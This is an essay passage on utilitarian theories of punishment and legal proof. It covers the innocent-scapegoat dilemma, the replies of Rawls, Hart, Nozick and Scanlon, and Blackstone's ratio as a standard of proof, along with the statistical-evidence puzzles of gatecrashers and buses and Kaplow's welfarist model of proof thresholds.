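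The reply is more convincing if we doubt the sheriff's forecast. Suppose that when sheriffs have been this sure of a riot, they have been right only one time in ten. The expected harm from continuing the search is then 1 death, which is less than the 1.5 from framing the man, even if the secret is certain to be kept. A sheriff who knows this record should refuse to frame him, but only because the forecast may be wrong, and not because the man is innocent.

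Binder and Smith (2000), in *Framed*, argue that the objection misreads Bentham. They point out that the critics cite no text in which the founders of utilitarian penal theory recommend framing anyone. On their reading, utility is a standard for democratic debate about policy, and it requires institutions that let the public know what the government is doing and with what results. The government therefore may not deceive the public, which rules out framing the innocent. This reading fits Bentham's support for open courts and published reasons, but it protects the innocent man only if punishing him requires deception. If the town council admitted in public that he was innocent and voted to hand him to the mob, it would deceive nobody. The vote would cause great alarm, but whether the welfare calculus condemned it would depend on how much.

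When Bentham discussed punishing innocent people, he chiefly had the families of offenders in mind. *The Rationale of Punishment* calls a punishment "mis-seated" when it falls on the wrong person. The legislator should never use such punishment where it is avoidable, but utility permits it, for the innocent as well as the guilty, where avoiding it would cause "preponderant inconvenience". Bentham answers the objection that this violates a fundamental principle of justice by saying that people constantly allude to such principles but nobody can find them. He also claims that punishing the innocent is avoidable wherever we can tell them from the guilty, apart from the suffering that spreads to an offender's family and friends. The sheriff can tell that the man is innocent, but a probable riot with ten deaths looks like a preponderant inconvenience, so the man is safe only if Bentham is right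 that punishing him is avoidable.

Rosen (2003), in *Classical Utilitarianism from Hume to Mill*, thinks later philosophers introduced this problem from outside Bentham's theory. Bentham assumed that punishment follows a breach of the law, and he relied on secondary principles, such as proportion between crimes and punishments, which he defended by their effects on happiness. Rosen traces the objection to F. H. Bradley, who asked whether ninety-nine men could hang a hundredth because they found it convenient, and to A. C. Ewing, who in 1929 treated the utilitarian theory of punishment as a theory of deterrence alone. Rosen's history seems right, but a standard can have consequences its author never considered, and even Rosen says only that Bentham's secondary principles would "generally" exclude punishing the innocent.

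### One more victim

Bentham made another argument, about property. Governments sometimes abolished official posts without compensating their holders, on the grounds that private interests must give way to the public interest. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, Bentham replies that if it is right to sacrifice one person's fortune to increase the fortunes of others, it is right to sacrifice a hundred or a thousand, because "you always have the same reason for adding one more". He concludes that if the first person's interest is not sacred, nobody's is.

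This works fairly well for posts. If abolishing one post saves the taxpayers £100, abolishing the next saves another £100. It works less well for the sheriff, because framing a second man for the same rape would save nobody. The sheriff would have the same reason again only when another riot threatened, and a utilitarian could answer that the reason would then be just as good.

Taken literally, the argument would also prevent a court from closing the noisy workshop, or a government from punishing thieves. Bentham's more moderate practical conclusion is to abolish useless posts but compensate the holders in full. This would protect the man in the sheriff's town, since nobody can compensate him after he is dead. But a utilitarian has to explain why compensation matters. If it matters in itself, there are some losses that larger gains cannot outweigh, and the sum is no longer the only standard.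 If it matters because uncompensated losses frighten people, keeping the loss secret again removes the objection.

### Rawls on judges and legislators

John Rawls defended utilitarianism before becoming one of its best-known critics. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) separates the justification of a practice from the justification of an action within it. In his example, a boy asks his father why a certain man went to jail, and the father answers that he robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father talks about protecting good people from bad ones. A judge answers the first question by looking back at what the man did, while a legislator answers the second by looking ahead to the effects of having prisons.

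Rawls applies this distinction to a case much like the sheriff's, published by the philosopher E. F. Carritt in 1947. A cruel crime has become common, the police can't catch the criminals, and "we" might hang an innocent man as an example. Rawls asks who "we" are. A utilitarian has to assess the institution that would give somebody this power, so Rawls imagines one and calls it "telishment". Under telishment, senior judges who have consulted the police chief, the justice minister and a group of legislators may convict an innocent man during a wave of similar crimes if they think it would benefit society.

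An official power to punish innocent people for the good of society, which Rawls calls "telishment", would be hard to keep in check. People could not be sure whether a convict was guilty or whether they would be next. Rawls compares criminal penalties to prices, which influence people only if they know them in advance. Telishment would be like a shop where prices change at random and customers learn them only after agreeing to buy.

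Even a little fear of telishment could outweigh the lives it saves. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country of a million people telishes one man a year and saves 6.5 lives on balance, each with forty years left. Shared among a million people, that is about two and a quarter hours of life each. If the average citizen loses more than that in a year to worry about telishment, the institution does more harm than good.

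For Rawls, the sheriff has no right to decide by the sum of welfare, just as a baseball player can't defend a move by arguing that it would make baseball a better game. Rawls also cites Bentham's remark that lawmakers never think it fit to let a judge decide whether to hang someone he believes is a thief, and so forbid the hanging unless a court has convicted and sentenced the thief. The position is close to that of the indirect utilitarian judge.

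Rawls claims only that his distinction makes unjust results "much less likely". A sheriff may know that his office forbids framing people and still wonder whether to do it. The argument gives a utilitarian legislator good reason to forbid framing and to punish sheriffs who try it, but it doesn't explain why a utilitarian sheriff should obey when he is sure that disobeying would save lives. J. J. C. Smart, an Australian utilitarian, called obedience in such cases rule worship.

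The other gap concerns punishments that are public and predictable. Suppose a law sends a deserter's brother to prison whenever the army can't catch the deserter. The threat may work very well, and because everyone knows the penalty beforehand, the comparison with random prices does not count against the law. Yet the brother is as innocent as the man in the sheriff's town. Such laws support McCloskey's view that rule utilitarianism is no better than act utilitarianism at avoiding unjust punishments.

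### Hart's two questions

One way to exclude the deserter's brother is to say that, by definition, only someone who broke the law can be punished. H. L. A. Hart called this the "definitional stop" and thought it avoided the question because, as Gardner (2008) explains in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, even if the word "punishment" implied guilt, we would still have to say why a society should prefer punishment to another practice that hurts people whether or not they are guilty.

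Hart's solution, in a 1959 essay, was to ask separately why a society should have punishment at all and whom it may punish. He agreed with Bentham that the general justifying aim of punishment is to reduce future wrongdoing. But he thought that its distribution, meaning who may suffer it and how much, needs its own principle, under which courts may punish only people who have broken the law. Course notes from Pomona College quote his example of a Nazi law against helping sick or destitute people of some racial group. The law is wicked, and those who break it may have done their duty. Yet punishing people who had not broken it would be a further injustice, so restricting punishment to offenders must matter whether or not the law's aims are good.

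Hart also argued that punishing only sane people who choose to break the law gives everyone a fair opportunity to avoid punishment and lets them plan their lives accordingly. The sheriff takes that opportunity away, because the man could have done nothing to avoid being hanged.

Someone who adopts Hart's answer has given up the idea that utility settles everything. According to Gardner, Hart accepted that officials might be justified in punishing an innocent person in an extreme case, but insisted that they would then be sacrificing something other than utility. Hart thought that for Rawls's utilitarian, such a case only trades a smaller amount of utility for a larger one, which leaves nothing to regret. Gardner thinks Hart overlooked that, on Rawls's account, a rule is itself a reason for action, so we can regret breaking it even if every rule ultimately serves happiness.

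The disagreement matters more for how the sheriff should feel than for what he should do. Hart doesn't say how many lives must be at stake before the exception applies, so a sheriff who expects eight deaths can't tell from Hart's account whether it covers his case.

### Accepting the conclusion

A utilitarian can also say that the sheriff should frame the man if the case is as McCloskey describes it. As *Innocence Lost* notes, a theory that regards punishment as a necessary evil cannot object to punishing an innocent person if doing so does enough good. Smart accepted this conclusion in 1973, though he admitted that he was unhappy about it even in his most utilitarian moods. He hoped that such cases were only logically possible and would never occur.

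This position is more defensible than its reputation suggests. The ten people who would die in the riot are innocent too, and anyone who tells the sheriff not to frame an innocent person should be ready to justify that to their families. The example also removes almost everything that makes framing people disastrous in practice. We have to assume that the sheriff can predict the riot, that nobody will ever discover the truth, and that he can't call in troops. Most people probably still doubt these assumptions after agreeing to make them, so their horror at the verdict is poor evidence about a case in which the assumptions are true.

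But a utilitarian who accepts this conclusion concedes McCloskey's main point. The man can then complain only that his death is a harm, which the sheriff has already counted. A utilitarian would also want sheriffs to grow up finding it unthinkable to punish an innocent person, because most sheriffs who were tempted to do so would be wrong about the facts. Oddly, in the rare case where the punishment really would be best for overall welfare, such a sheriff would fail to do what is right by utilitarian standards.

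### The separateness of persons

By 1971, when he published *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls had come to think utilitarianism was mistaken at a deeper level. A person may sensibly accept a painful operation for years of better health, because the same person gets both. Rawls thought utilitarianism applies this reasoning to a whole society, as if an impartial observer had combined everyone's desires into a single life. He concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

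Robert Nozick developed a similar idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that there are only individual people, each with one life, and no social entity that makes a sacrifice for its own good. In his view, using one person for the benefit of others benefits only those others. Bentham would have agreed that no such entity exists, since he called the community a fictitious body. But he inferred that the public interest must be the sum of individual interests, whereas Nozick inferred that no one exists whose gains could make up for the victim's loss.

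Nozick also discussed punishing an innocent man to calm a mob. Someone might defend this by counting violations of rights instead of pleasures and pains, since the punishment would violate one man's rights but prevent the mob from violating many people's. Nozick called this view a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. He thought of rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, even reducing violations of rights. He left open whether they still hold when the alternative is a catastrophe.

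The separateness of persons does not by itself protect the innocent man in the sheriff's town, so he needs a side constraint as well. The ten people who would die in the riot are also separate persons, and no one can compensate them either. But the sheriff would be responsible for killing him, while the rioters would be responsible for the ten deaths. Bentham's sum includes how much harm happens and to whom, but not who does it.

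Hanafy looks for a constraint within Bentham's own theory. Late in life, Bentham worried that people might use the phrase "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" to justify sacrificing a minority. He imagined 4,001 equally happy people, of whom 2,001 enslave the other 2,000 and take everything they have. Total happiness falls, he argued, because people can suffer more than they can enjoy. Hanafy points out that this argument wouldn't protect a single victim whose loss benefited the other 4,000. Hanafy proposes that the state must treat each person's chance to pursue happiness as equally valuable, and so may punish only those who have injured others. On this view, the sheriff in a town of 101 people should ask why the chance of any one of the hundred matters more than that of the man he would frame, rather than weigh 100 against 1.

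This rule would save the man, but Bentham's idea of equality probably does not lead to it. Bentham treats people as equals by counting equal pleasures and pains the same, whoever feels them, which is why a hundred people can outweigh one.

### The man in the transmitter room

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon gives an example without any lying, killing or false accusation. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. It has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. His rescuers can free him only by taking the station off the air for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that has a huge audience and another hour to run. Jones's injuries will not get worse if they wait.

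Suppose an hour of the shocks reduces Jones's happiness by 60,000 units, and missing fifteen minutes of football reduces each viewer's by 1 unit. With 60,000 viewers, the totals are equal. With a million, leaving Jones where he is produces 940,000 more units of happiness than rescuing him. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should free Jones at once, however many people are watching. On Scanlon's theory, we should act on principles nobody could reasonably reject, and objections to a principle have to come from individuals one at a time. Jones can object to losing 60,000 units, far more than the 1 unit any viewer can object to losing.

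In his argument about abolished posts, Bentham claimed that a saving divided among the whole public is too small for anyone to feel, while the person who loses the post feels the entire loss. This argument does not help Jones, because football fans notice when the screen goes blank.

Comparing people one at a time doesn't protect the man whom the sheriff might frame. Each of the ten potential riot victims has as much to lose as he does, and Scanlon favors the larger group when the harms to individuals are equally serious. So a ban on adding up small benefits would protect Jones, but it wouldn't save the innocent man unless the law also forbids punishing people for what they haven't done.

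In his 1997 article "Comparing Harms", the utilitarian philosopher Alastair Norcross defended adding up small harms. One of his arguments, adapted here to Jones, uses a series of small steps. An hour of agony for one person seems less bad than 59 minutes of it for ten people, which in turn seems less bad than 58 minutes for a hundred people. If we continue in this way and then make the pain gradually milder, we eventually reach a trivial annoyance for an enormous number of people. If each step makes things worse, that outcome must be worse than the original hour of agony. Critics have to reject one of the steps or deny that "worse than" carries over from step to step, and both are awkward.

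The argument may show that some number of small losses outweighs Jones's hour of agony, but it doesn't show that a World Cup television audience is large enough. By the time the agony lasts one minute, the series has 10^59 sufferers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

Norcross's speed-limit example uses more realistic numbers. A lower limit on fast roads would save some lives but make millions of journeys slower. Most people don't think it's wrong for a government to keep the higher limit, so they seem to accept that many small conveniences can outweigh a few deaths.

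An opponent can reply that each driver runs a small risk and enjoys the faster journeys. But we can describe Jones's case in the same way. If each of a million viewers were equally likely to be the one under the equipment, each would face an expected loss of 0.06 units if the rule were not to interrupt the match, and a certain loss of 1 if the rule were to interrupt it. Before the accident, every viewer who cared only about the expected result would vote to let the match continue, though Jones would vote against it afterwards. A legislator can reasonably take the point of view from before the accident, but a court decides the case after it, when the victim is known to be Jones.

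### Can fairness make everyone worse off?

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who teach law and economics at Harvard, used the earlier point of view to attack every principle that competes with welfare. In *Fairness Versus Welfare* (2003), they state the thesis of their book of the same name, that we should assess social policies entirely by their effects on people's well-being and give no independent weight to fairness, except for ideas about how to distribute well-being. This view, called welfarism, is broader than Bentham's because a welfarist may give extra weight to people who are badly off, and could therefore side with Jones. But whether someone committed a crime is not a fact about anyone's well-being, so no such weighting would give the sheriff a reason to treat an innocent man differently from a guilty one who would suffer equally.

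Their simplest argument assumes that everyone is in the same position. Suppose the sheriff's town has 1,000 residents, each equally likely to be the man framed or one of the people killed. Each has a 0.8 per cent chance of dying if the law forbids framing, and a 0.15 per cent chance if the law allows it and the framing stays secret. Anyone who cares only about survival will prefer the law that allows framing, so a principle that forbids it gives every resident worse prospects.

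Kaplow and Shavell also proved a general result using the Pareto principle. Under this principle, we should choose one option over another if it is better for everyone.

1. Suppose a method of judging policies gives weight to something besides well-being.
2. Then there can be two situations, A and B, that are equally good for every individual, although the method ranks A above B.
3. Improve B very slightly by giving everyone a little more of something they all want.
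4. If the improvement is small enough, the method still ranks A above the improved B.
5. But everyone is better off in the improved B, so the method violates the Pareto principle.

For instance, suppose 1,000 residents each expect 100 units of well-being whether or not the law allows framing innocent people, and a believer in fairness deducts 5 units from the total if it does. If each resident gets an extra 0.001 units under the law that allows framing, that law's total rises by 1. It is still 4 units below the total under a law that forbids framing, even though every resident expects to be better off with framing allowed.

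The proof is valid, and it is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks fairness matters apart from its effects. Kaplow and Shavell do count people's feelings about fairness. If residents hate living under a law that allows framing, their distress reduces their well-being and belongs in the calculation. But then fairness counts only as far as people care about it, and a town full of bigots may not care much whether this man is treated fairly.

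Some critics question the fourth step, which assumes that a tiny improvement can't suddenly reverse the ranking. The legal scholar Howard Chang accepted the proof but argued that a person could apply fairness only in cases where no alternative would be better for everyone. That avoids the contradiction but creates an abrupt switch. The ban on framing would be lifted if all 1,000 residents stood to gain a penny from lifting it, but would stay if 999 stood to gain a fortune and one to lose a penny.

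Others deny that rights are a way of ranking outcomes. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein criticised the book on these grounds. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Welfarist versus deontological principles*, complained that he had not seriously addressed most of their analysis of particular areas of law, including contracts, procedural rights and punishment. They have a point, because a defender of rights owes people an explanation of why they should live under a rule they all expect to make them worse off.

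The argument is much weaker in court, because the Pareto principle applies only when nobody loses, and by the time of the trial the defendant stands to lose his life. Kaplow and Shavell can answer that a sound principle should support the same decision before and after we know who will be harmed. The defendant may reply that he never agreed to take the risk. The residents of McCloskey's town didn't share the risk equally either, since the mob threatens only black people and the sheriff would frame only a black man. If people who all faced the same danger had actually consented in advance, that would be some reason to hold him to the agreement. But the sheriff can only guess what the man would have agreed to, and can't ask him without revealing the plan.

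## Holding people liable on statistics alone

Unlike McCloskey's sheriff, who knows that the man he might frame is innocent, a trial court seldom knows for certain whether the defendant is guilty. It has evidence that makes guilt more or less probable, and whatever it decides may be a mistake. A follower of Bentham can multiply the harm of each possible mistake by its probability and choose the verdict with the lower expected harm. This gives a standard of proof, but one that sometimes leads to verdicts most people find unjust.

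### The least harmful standard

The law professor John Kaplan set out the calculation in a 1968 article in the *Stanford Law Review*. Let *p* be the probability that the defendant is guilty, *Ci* the harm of condemning an innocent person, and *Cg* the harm of freeing a guilty one.

1. Condemning the defendant is a mistake only if he is innocent, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *Ci*.
2. Freeing him is a mistake only if he is guilty, so the expected harm is *p* × *Cg*.
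3. The court should condemn him if the first figure is smaller than the second, which means that

*p > Ci ÷ (Ci + Cg)*

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the court should condemn whenever *p* is above 0.5. American courts use roughly this standard in civil cases, where the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. If condemning an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, the standard is 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) cites a survey in which federal judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at about 90 per cent on average.

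The formula sets how sure jurors should be before they act on a belief that may be false, not what they should believe. This is a reply to the objection, mentioned in MIT OpenCourseWare's class notes *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, that jurors should try to find the truth, not maximise utility.

Lawyers often say that grave charges need stronger proof because the accused has more to lose. Kaplow replies that high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse too. If wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are both a hundred times as harmful in a murder trial as in a theft trial, the formula gives the same standard of proof for the two trials.

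### Ten guilty men

The ratio of ten to one comes from William Blackstone, whose lectures Bentham had heard at Oxford. Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Volokh's *n Guilty Men* (1997) collects many other ratios. If we read each as a ratio of harms, the formula turns it into a standard of proof.

| Source of the ratio | Guilty people per innocent one | Required probability |
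|---|---|---|
| Matthew Hale, 17th century | 5 | 0.833 |
| William Blackstone, 1760s | 10 | 0.909 |
| John Fortescue, 1471 | 20 | 0.952 |
| Benjamin Franklin | 100 | 0.990 |
| Moses Maimonides, 12th century | 1,000 | 0.999 |

Bentham mocked this escalation. In a passage that Volokh quotes, he warns against "sentimental exaggerations which tend to give crime impunity" and describes writers competing for public applause by raising the number of guilty men they would free to spare one innocent, from several to ten, a hundred and a thousand. The most extreme writers demand absolute certainty, and Bentham objected that nobody could then be punished. His objection fits the formula, in which the standard reaches 1 only if condemning an innocent person is infinitely worse than freeing a guilty one.

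Bentham doesn't offer a ratio of his own in that passage, but his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827) contains a rough method for weighing witnesses. As Kaplow describes it, the court gives each witness a score from −10, strongly against a fact, to 10, strongly for it, and accepts the fact if the total is above zero. Three witnesses who score 6, −2 and −3 would establish it by a single point. The method makes no allowance for wrongly accepting a fact being worse than wrongly rejecting it, or the reverse.

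The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen complained that Blackstone's maxim leaves out what the guilty men have been doing. The formula can take this into account, but the result is alarming. Suppose that condemning an innocent person does 10 units of harm, but freeing a guilty poisoner does 30, because he will poison others. The standard of proof then falls to a 0.25 probability of guilt, so under the formula the court should convict a man who is 70 per cent likely to be innocent.

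Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, accepted this kind of comparison. He wanted courts to ask whether citizens had more to fear from wrongful convictions or from the crimes that would follow wrongful acquittals. Even Nozick, who thought that rights limit the pursuit of any goal, wrote that the most effective system minimises "the expected value of unearned harm to me", whether from crime or from unjust punishment. Both writers saw that either mistake harms innocent people. This is persuasive when we choose a standard for everyone, but less so to an innocent defendant, who already knows that the harm he faces is wrongful punishment.

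The ratio people accept is also hard to establish. Bastian, in *Aversion to Error*, reports research in which Americans rated wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals as equally bad. If they meant it, criminal courts should convict when guilt is 51 per cent likely, which few of them would probably want. *The Blackstone ratio, modified* (2025), in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, re-examines what lawyers, judges and academics usually take the maxim to mean.

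Blackstone's ratio compares the harm of convicting an innocent person with the harm of freeing a guilty one, but people often misread it as a ratio of how many times each mistake occurs. Suppose a hundred defendants each have a 95 per cent chance of being guilty. Under Blackstone's ratio the court should convict them all, since 0.95 is above the conviction threshold of 0.91. It will then convict about five innocent people and free no guilty ones.

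### The gatecrashers

In 1977 the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave an example of what the formula can require. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The other 501 climbed over the fence. Nobody issued tickets or saw who climbed, and the organisers sue one spectator, John, for the price of admission. The probability that he is a gatecrasher is 0.501, so under the civil standard he should pay.

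The organisers have the same case against everyone else in the stands. The court would make 499 mistakes by holding all thousand people liable and 501 by holding nobody liable. If each mistake does equal harm, the calculus favours holding everyone liable by a margin of two mistakes, even though the organisers would then have 1,499 payments for a thousand seats.

A utilitarian might prefer to charge each spectator 50.1 per cent of the price, so that the organisers recover exactly what they lost. Everyone who paid at the gate would then have to pay about half as much again, overpaying by a total of about 250 admissions, and the gatecrashers would underpay by about the same amount. The total error, at 500 admissions, is no smaller than before, though spreading it thinly may hurt less.

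The case is still troubling when the margin is wide. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) uses a stadium where only ten out of a thousand spectators bought tickets. Each spectator is 99 per cent likely to be a gatecrasher, which is well above the criminal standard that Blackstone's ratio implies. If wrongful convictions count ten times as much as wrongful acquittals, convicting everyone does 100 units of harm and acquitting everyone does 990. Yet convicting John on this evidence seems wrong.

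### The bus and the witness

Another of their examples compares two kinds of evidence. A bus causes harm, and a witness who is right about 70 per cent of the time identifies it as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. Courts will accept her testimony and may hold the company liable. If there is no witness but the company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area, courts will usually refuse to hold it liable, although the chance of a mistake is 30 per cent in both cases.

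In experiments that the psychologist Gary Wells published in 1992, people were told that a company owned 80 per cent of the buses on a road where a bus had caused an accident. They thought it about 80 per cent likely that the bus was the company's, but few would hold the company liable. Many more would do so if a witness who was right 80 per cent of the time said the bus was the company's. The reluctance to rely on the ownership figure did not come from misjudging the probability.

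The courts are less consistent. Enoch and Fisher, in *Sense and “Sensitivity”* (2015), note that judges often exclude statistical evidence even when it makes liability as probable as evidence about the individual would. But in 1980 a Michigan appeals court accepted as evidence against the car-hire firm Hertz the fact that it owned 90 per cent of the yellow trucks bearing its logo.

Enoch and colleagues think the witness's testimony and the market share are both evidence about this bus, and that the witness's reliability is itself a statistic. So in their view, saying that the testimony is about this bus while the market share is only about buses in general just restates the problem. They also think a court would be punishing John for gatecrashing, and would use his membership of a group only as evidence that he did it. They therefore reject the complaint that it would be punishing him for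 belonging to the group.

John can still complain that he has no way to answer, like the workshop owner when the court relied on a register of other people's closures. The bus company can test the witness's eyesight or show that it was dark, but John can only say that he paid, and everybody else can say the same. Tribe argued in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that mathematical methods conflict with other important values of a trial even if they make verdicts more accurate. A fair chance to reply seems to be one of those values.

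DNA evidence makes the question harder. Suppose ten million people could have committed a murder, one person in a billion has the DNA profile found at the scene, and the police have no other evidence against a man who matches it. We should expect about 0.01 innocent people to match, so he is about 99 per cent likely to be guilty. The figure is the same for the spectators in the nearly ticketless stadium, but courts trust DNA far more.

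### Causes, sensitivity and explanations

Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, argued in 1986 that evidence about an individual must be causally connected in the right way to what it is supposed to prove. If the witness is right, she reported a blue bus because one was there. The accident did not cause the company's market share. A DNA match also passes this test if the suspect is guilty, since he left the sample that matches.

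Enoch and colleagues object that Thomson relies on a causal theory of knowledge, which most philosophers now reject. Market share may also have some causal connection with accidents, because a company that runs more buses has more chances to hit someone. And the causal link can't fully justify relying on DNA evidence. An innocent man who shared the profile would produce the same laboratory report, and only statistics about how rare the profile is make such a coincidence unlikely.

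Their own proposal begins with a lottery. You hold one ticket in a million, and the draw has taken place, but you haven't heard the result. You can be almost certain that you lost, yet you don't seem to know it. If you read the winning numbers in a newspaper, you do know, even if the chance of a misprint means the odds that you lost are exactly the same as before. The difference is that if you had won, you would probably have read the winning number in the newspaper and not believed you had lost. A belief is *sensitive* if you would most probably not have held it had it been false.

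The witness's evidence passes this test. If the bus had belonged to another company, she would probably not have called it blue, and the court would not have held Blue Bus liable. The market share fails, because it would have been 70 per cent whoever owned the bus. The stadium statistics also fail, because if John had bought a ticket, there would still have been 989 gatecrashers and the court would still have convicted him. DNA evidence passes, because an innocent man's DNA would probably not have been at the scene.

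Cohen's original figures are awkward for the test. If John is one of the 501 gatecrashers and had paid instead, there would have been 500 people on each side. The probability would no longer have been above one half, so the court would not have held him liable. A correct verdict against him is therefore sensitive, but only because the numbers are so close. With 502 gatecrashers, it would not be. Nobody would think that one more gatecrasher makes this much difference to the quality of the evidence against John.

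The legal scholar Michael Pardo argued that the law should instead require *safety*, which roughly means that the court could not easily have been wrong. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre defended their account against him and doubted that safety has the value he claims for it.

Martin Smith, also a philosopher, argues that we expect an explanation if a witness turns out to be wrong, such as bad light or a lie, but not if John turns out to have paid, because we knew all along that some spectators had. Smith says that evidence gives *normic support* to a conclusion when the conclusion could be false only if something abnormal had happened that needs explaining. This fits John's complaint that he has no way to answer, because the defence can investigate whether a witness lied or saw badly, but has no such explanation to investigate when the evidence is only statistical.

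Enoch and colleagues reply that it is unclear which mistakes call for explanation, and that a mistake harms the defendant equally whether or not we can explain it. DNA evidence is also a problem for Smith's test. When one person in a billion has a profile, an innocent person who shares it with the killer is unlucky, but nothing abnormal need have happened. The test therefore seems to exclude a DNA match without other evidence, even when guilt is 99 per cent likely, while admitting a witness who is wrong three times in ten.

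All these tests can require a court to reject the more accurate evidence. Enoch and colleagues ask which of two legal systems you would choose for your children. In one, courts convict only when they know, or think they know, that the accused is guilty. In the other, courts care less about knowledge but convict fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose the second, and call the preference for the first a kind of fetishism about knowledge. They accept that the objection also applies to their own sensitivity test. They think the test explains why people distrust statistics but doesn't justify the same distrust in law. They return to the point in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, and *Statistical Evidence* (2022) likewise finds that theories of good belief don't straightforwardly imply that statistics can't support liability.

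The choice between the two systems is less one-sided than it looks. Parents choosing for their children don't know who will face trial, so they prefer fewer mistakes. But an innocent defendant wants to know whether the court had any reason to single him out.

### John at the fence

Their justification for the law's distrust is practical. They adapt it from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico, who argued that trials should give people good reasons to obey the law before any trial takes place. A rule of evidence does this only if a person's chance of punishment depends on what he decides to do:

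*incentive to obey = penalty × (chance of punishment if he offends − chance if he obeys)*

Suppose admission to a stadium costs 10 and the fine for gatecrashing is 100. John, standing outside, sees nearly everyone climbing the fence. If courts convict on statistics, he will have to pay the fine if he enters, with or without a ticket. Buying a ticket would then cost him 110 and climbing 100, so he climbs or goes home. If courts insist on individual evidence, and convict 20 per cent of gatecrashers and 1 per cent of ticket-holders, the expected cost is 20 for climbing and 11 for buying a ticket, which gives John a reason to buy one.

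Considering how a ruling affects later behavior repairs much of the utilitarian case. The comparison of 499 mistakes with 501 assumed that the crowd's behavior was fixed, but the next crowd will know how the court decided. If the court held everyone liable to avoid two mistakes, hardly anyone might pay at the next rodeo.

The same reasoning applies to the bus companies. Suppose a town has two bus companies and 100 unwitnessed bus accidents a year, of which Blue Bus causes 70 and Red Bus causes 30. If courts always hold the company with the larger market share liable, Blue Bus pays for all 100 accidents, and Red Bus saves nothing by driving more carefully. Charging each company in proportion to the number of buses it runs would make Red Bus pay something, but the more careful company would then pay for some of the other's accidents.

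Enoch and colleagues concede that the argument from incentives doesn't fit every case. Courts hear evidence of motive, although a person's motive, like the behaviour of the crowd, is usually fixed before he decides what to do. And if a would-be burglar stays at home, there may be no burglary to link to him with statistics. They conclude that where relying on statistics doesn't harm incentives, the law has no practical reason to treat statistics as worse than other evidence.

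That would leave John unprotected whenever the court's decision affects nobody's future behaviour. If the rodeo was the last one ever, and nobody had foreseen that a court might rely on head counts, the incentive argument would not help him. He would have to pay again, and the fact that he had already paid would make no difference. The utilitarian reply about the sheriff has a similar gap, since it protected the innocent man only as long as other people might find out.

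### Kaplow's threshold

Kaplow takes the argument about incentives much further. In his article on proof, he asks how strong the evidence should be if the only aim is to maximise welfare, as he and Shavell had argued it should be. He concludes that the answer has almost nothing to do with how likely it is that the defendant did it.

In his basic model, some people have opportunities to do harmful things and others to do harmless things that look similar, such as driving just under the speed limit. Inspectors bring some of each group to court. The evidence tends to be stronger against those who did harm, but the two groups overlap. If the court accepts weaker evidence, the expected penalty rises for both. This deters some harmful acts and also discourages, or "chills", some harmless ones. The court should keep lowering the threshold as long as

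*harmful acts deterred × (harm − benefit to the offender) > harmless acts chilled × benefit to the person*

In Kaplow's illustration, a slightly lower threshold raises the expected penalty from 100 to 110 for a harmful act and from 10 to 12 for a harmless one. This deters people whose benefit from the act lies between the old and new expected penalties, so they give up an average benefit of about 105 for a harmful act and 11 for a harmless one. Each harmful act does 300 units of harm. The numbers of acts below are invented.

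| | Harmful acts | Harmless acts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty | 100 → 110 | 10 → 12 |
| Acts given up | 50 | 400 |
| Effect of each on welfare | 300 − 105 = +195 | −11 |
| Total | +9,750 | −4,400 |

The court should therefore accept the weaker evidence. If the change deterred only 20 harmful acts, the gain would be 3,900, and the court should keep the threshold where it is or raise it. The table does not show the probability that a particular defendant is guilty.

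That probability depends on which cases come to court. Suppose a piece of evidence appears in 10 per cent of harmful cases and 5 per cent of harmless ones. If the court sees 100 of each, the evidence will appear in 10 harmful cases and 5 harmless ones, so a defendant with that evidence against them is 67 per cent likely to be guilty. If the court sees 20 harmful cases and 100 harmless ones, the evidence will appear in 2 harmful cases and 5 harmless ones, and the probability is only 29 per cent. Kaplow argues that the best threshold could match either probability, or any other.

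Demanding stronger evidence can increase the number of innocent people whom courts punish. Suppose a court hears 1,000 cases a year over harmless acts and wrongly penalises the defendant in 5 per cent of them, or 50 people. It raises the threshold of evidence, and the error rate falls to 3 per cent. But people now fear the law less, so they do more of the harmless things that look suspicious. If 2,000 such cases reach the court each year, it will wrongly penalise 60 people.

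*Deterrence vs Judicial Error* also separates accuracy from incentives. It argues that the common-law standard of proof may give people the strongest incentives to behave well, but does not minimise expected error, contrary to what legal writers usually claim. It interprets the higher standard in civil-law countries as a compromise between good incentives and avoiding mistakes as an end in itself.

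On Kaplow's approach, the court should not hold spectators liable on statistics alone, even though the organisers would have won under a 0.5 standard of proof. The head count is equally strong evidence against those who paid and those who didn't, so relying on it would keep honest people away without giving anybody a reason to buy a ticket. A welfarist who considers future behaviour therefore agrees with the courts, but because of these incentives rather than fairness to John.

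Kaplow concedes that the quantities are hard to measure in practice and vary from one kind of case to another, but he argues that a court applying the more-likely-than-not rule properly would need nearly all the same facts. He also compares courts with doctors, who don't wait until a disease is more likely than not before they act. A vaccine can be worth having even if the chance of catching the disease is below one in a thousand. But the patient who risks the side effects also gains the protection, whereas a defendant bears the penalty and other people get most of the benefit. Kaplow thinks the comparison fits better when an official is deciding about future conduct, such as whether to grant a licence.

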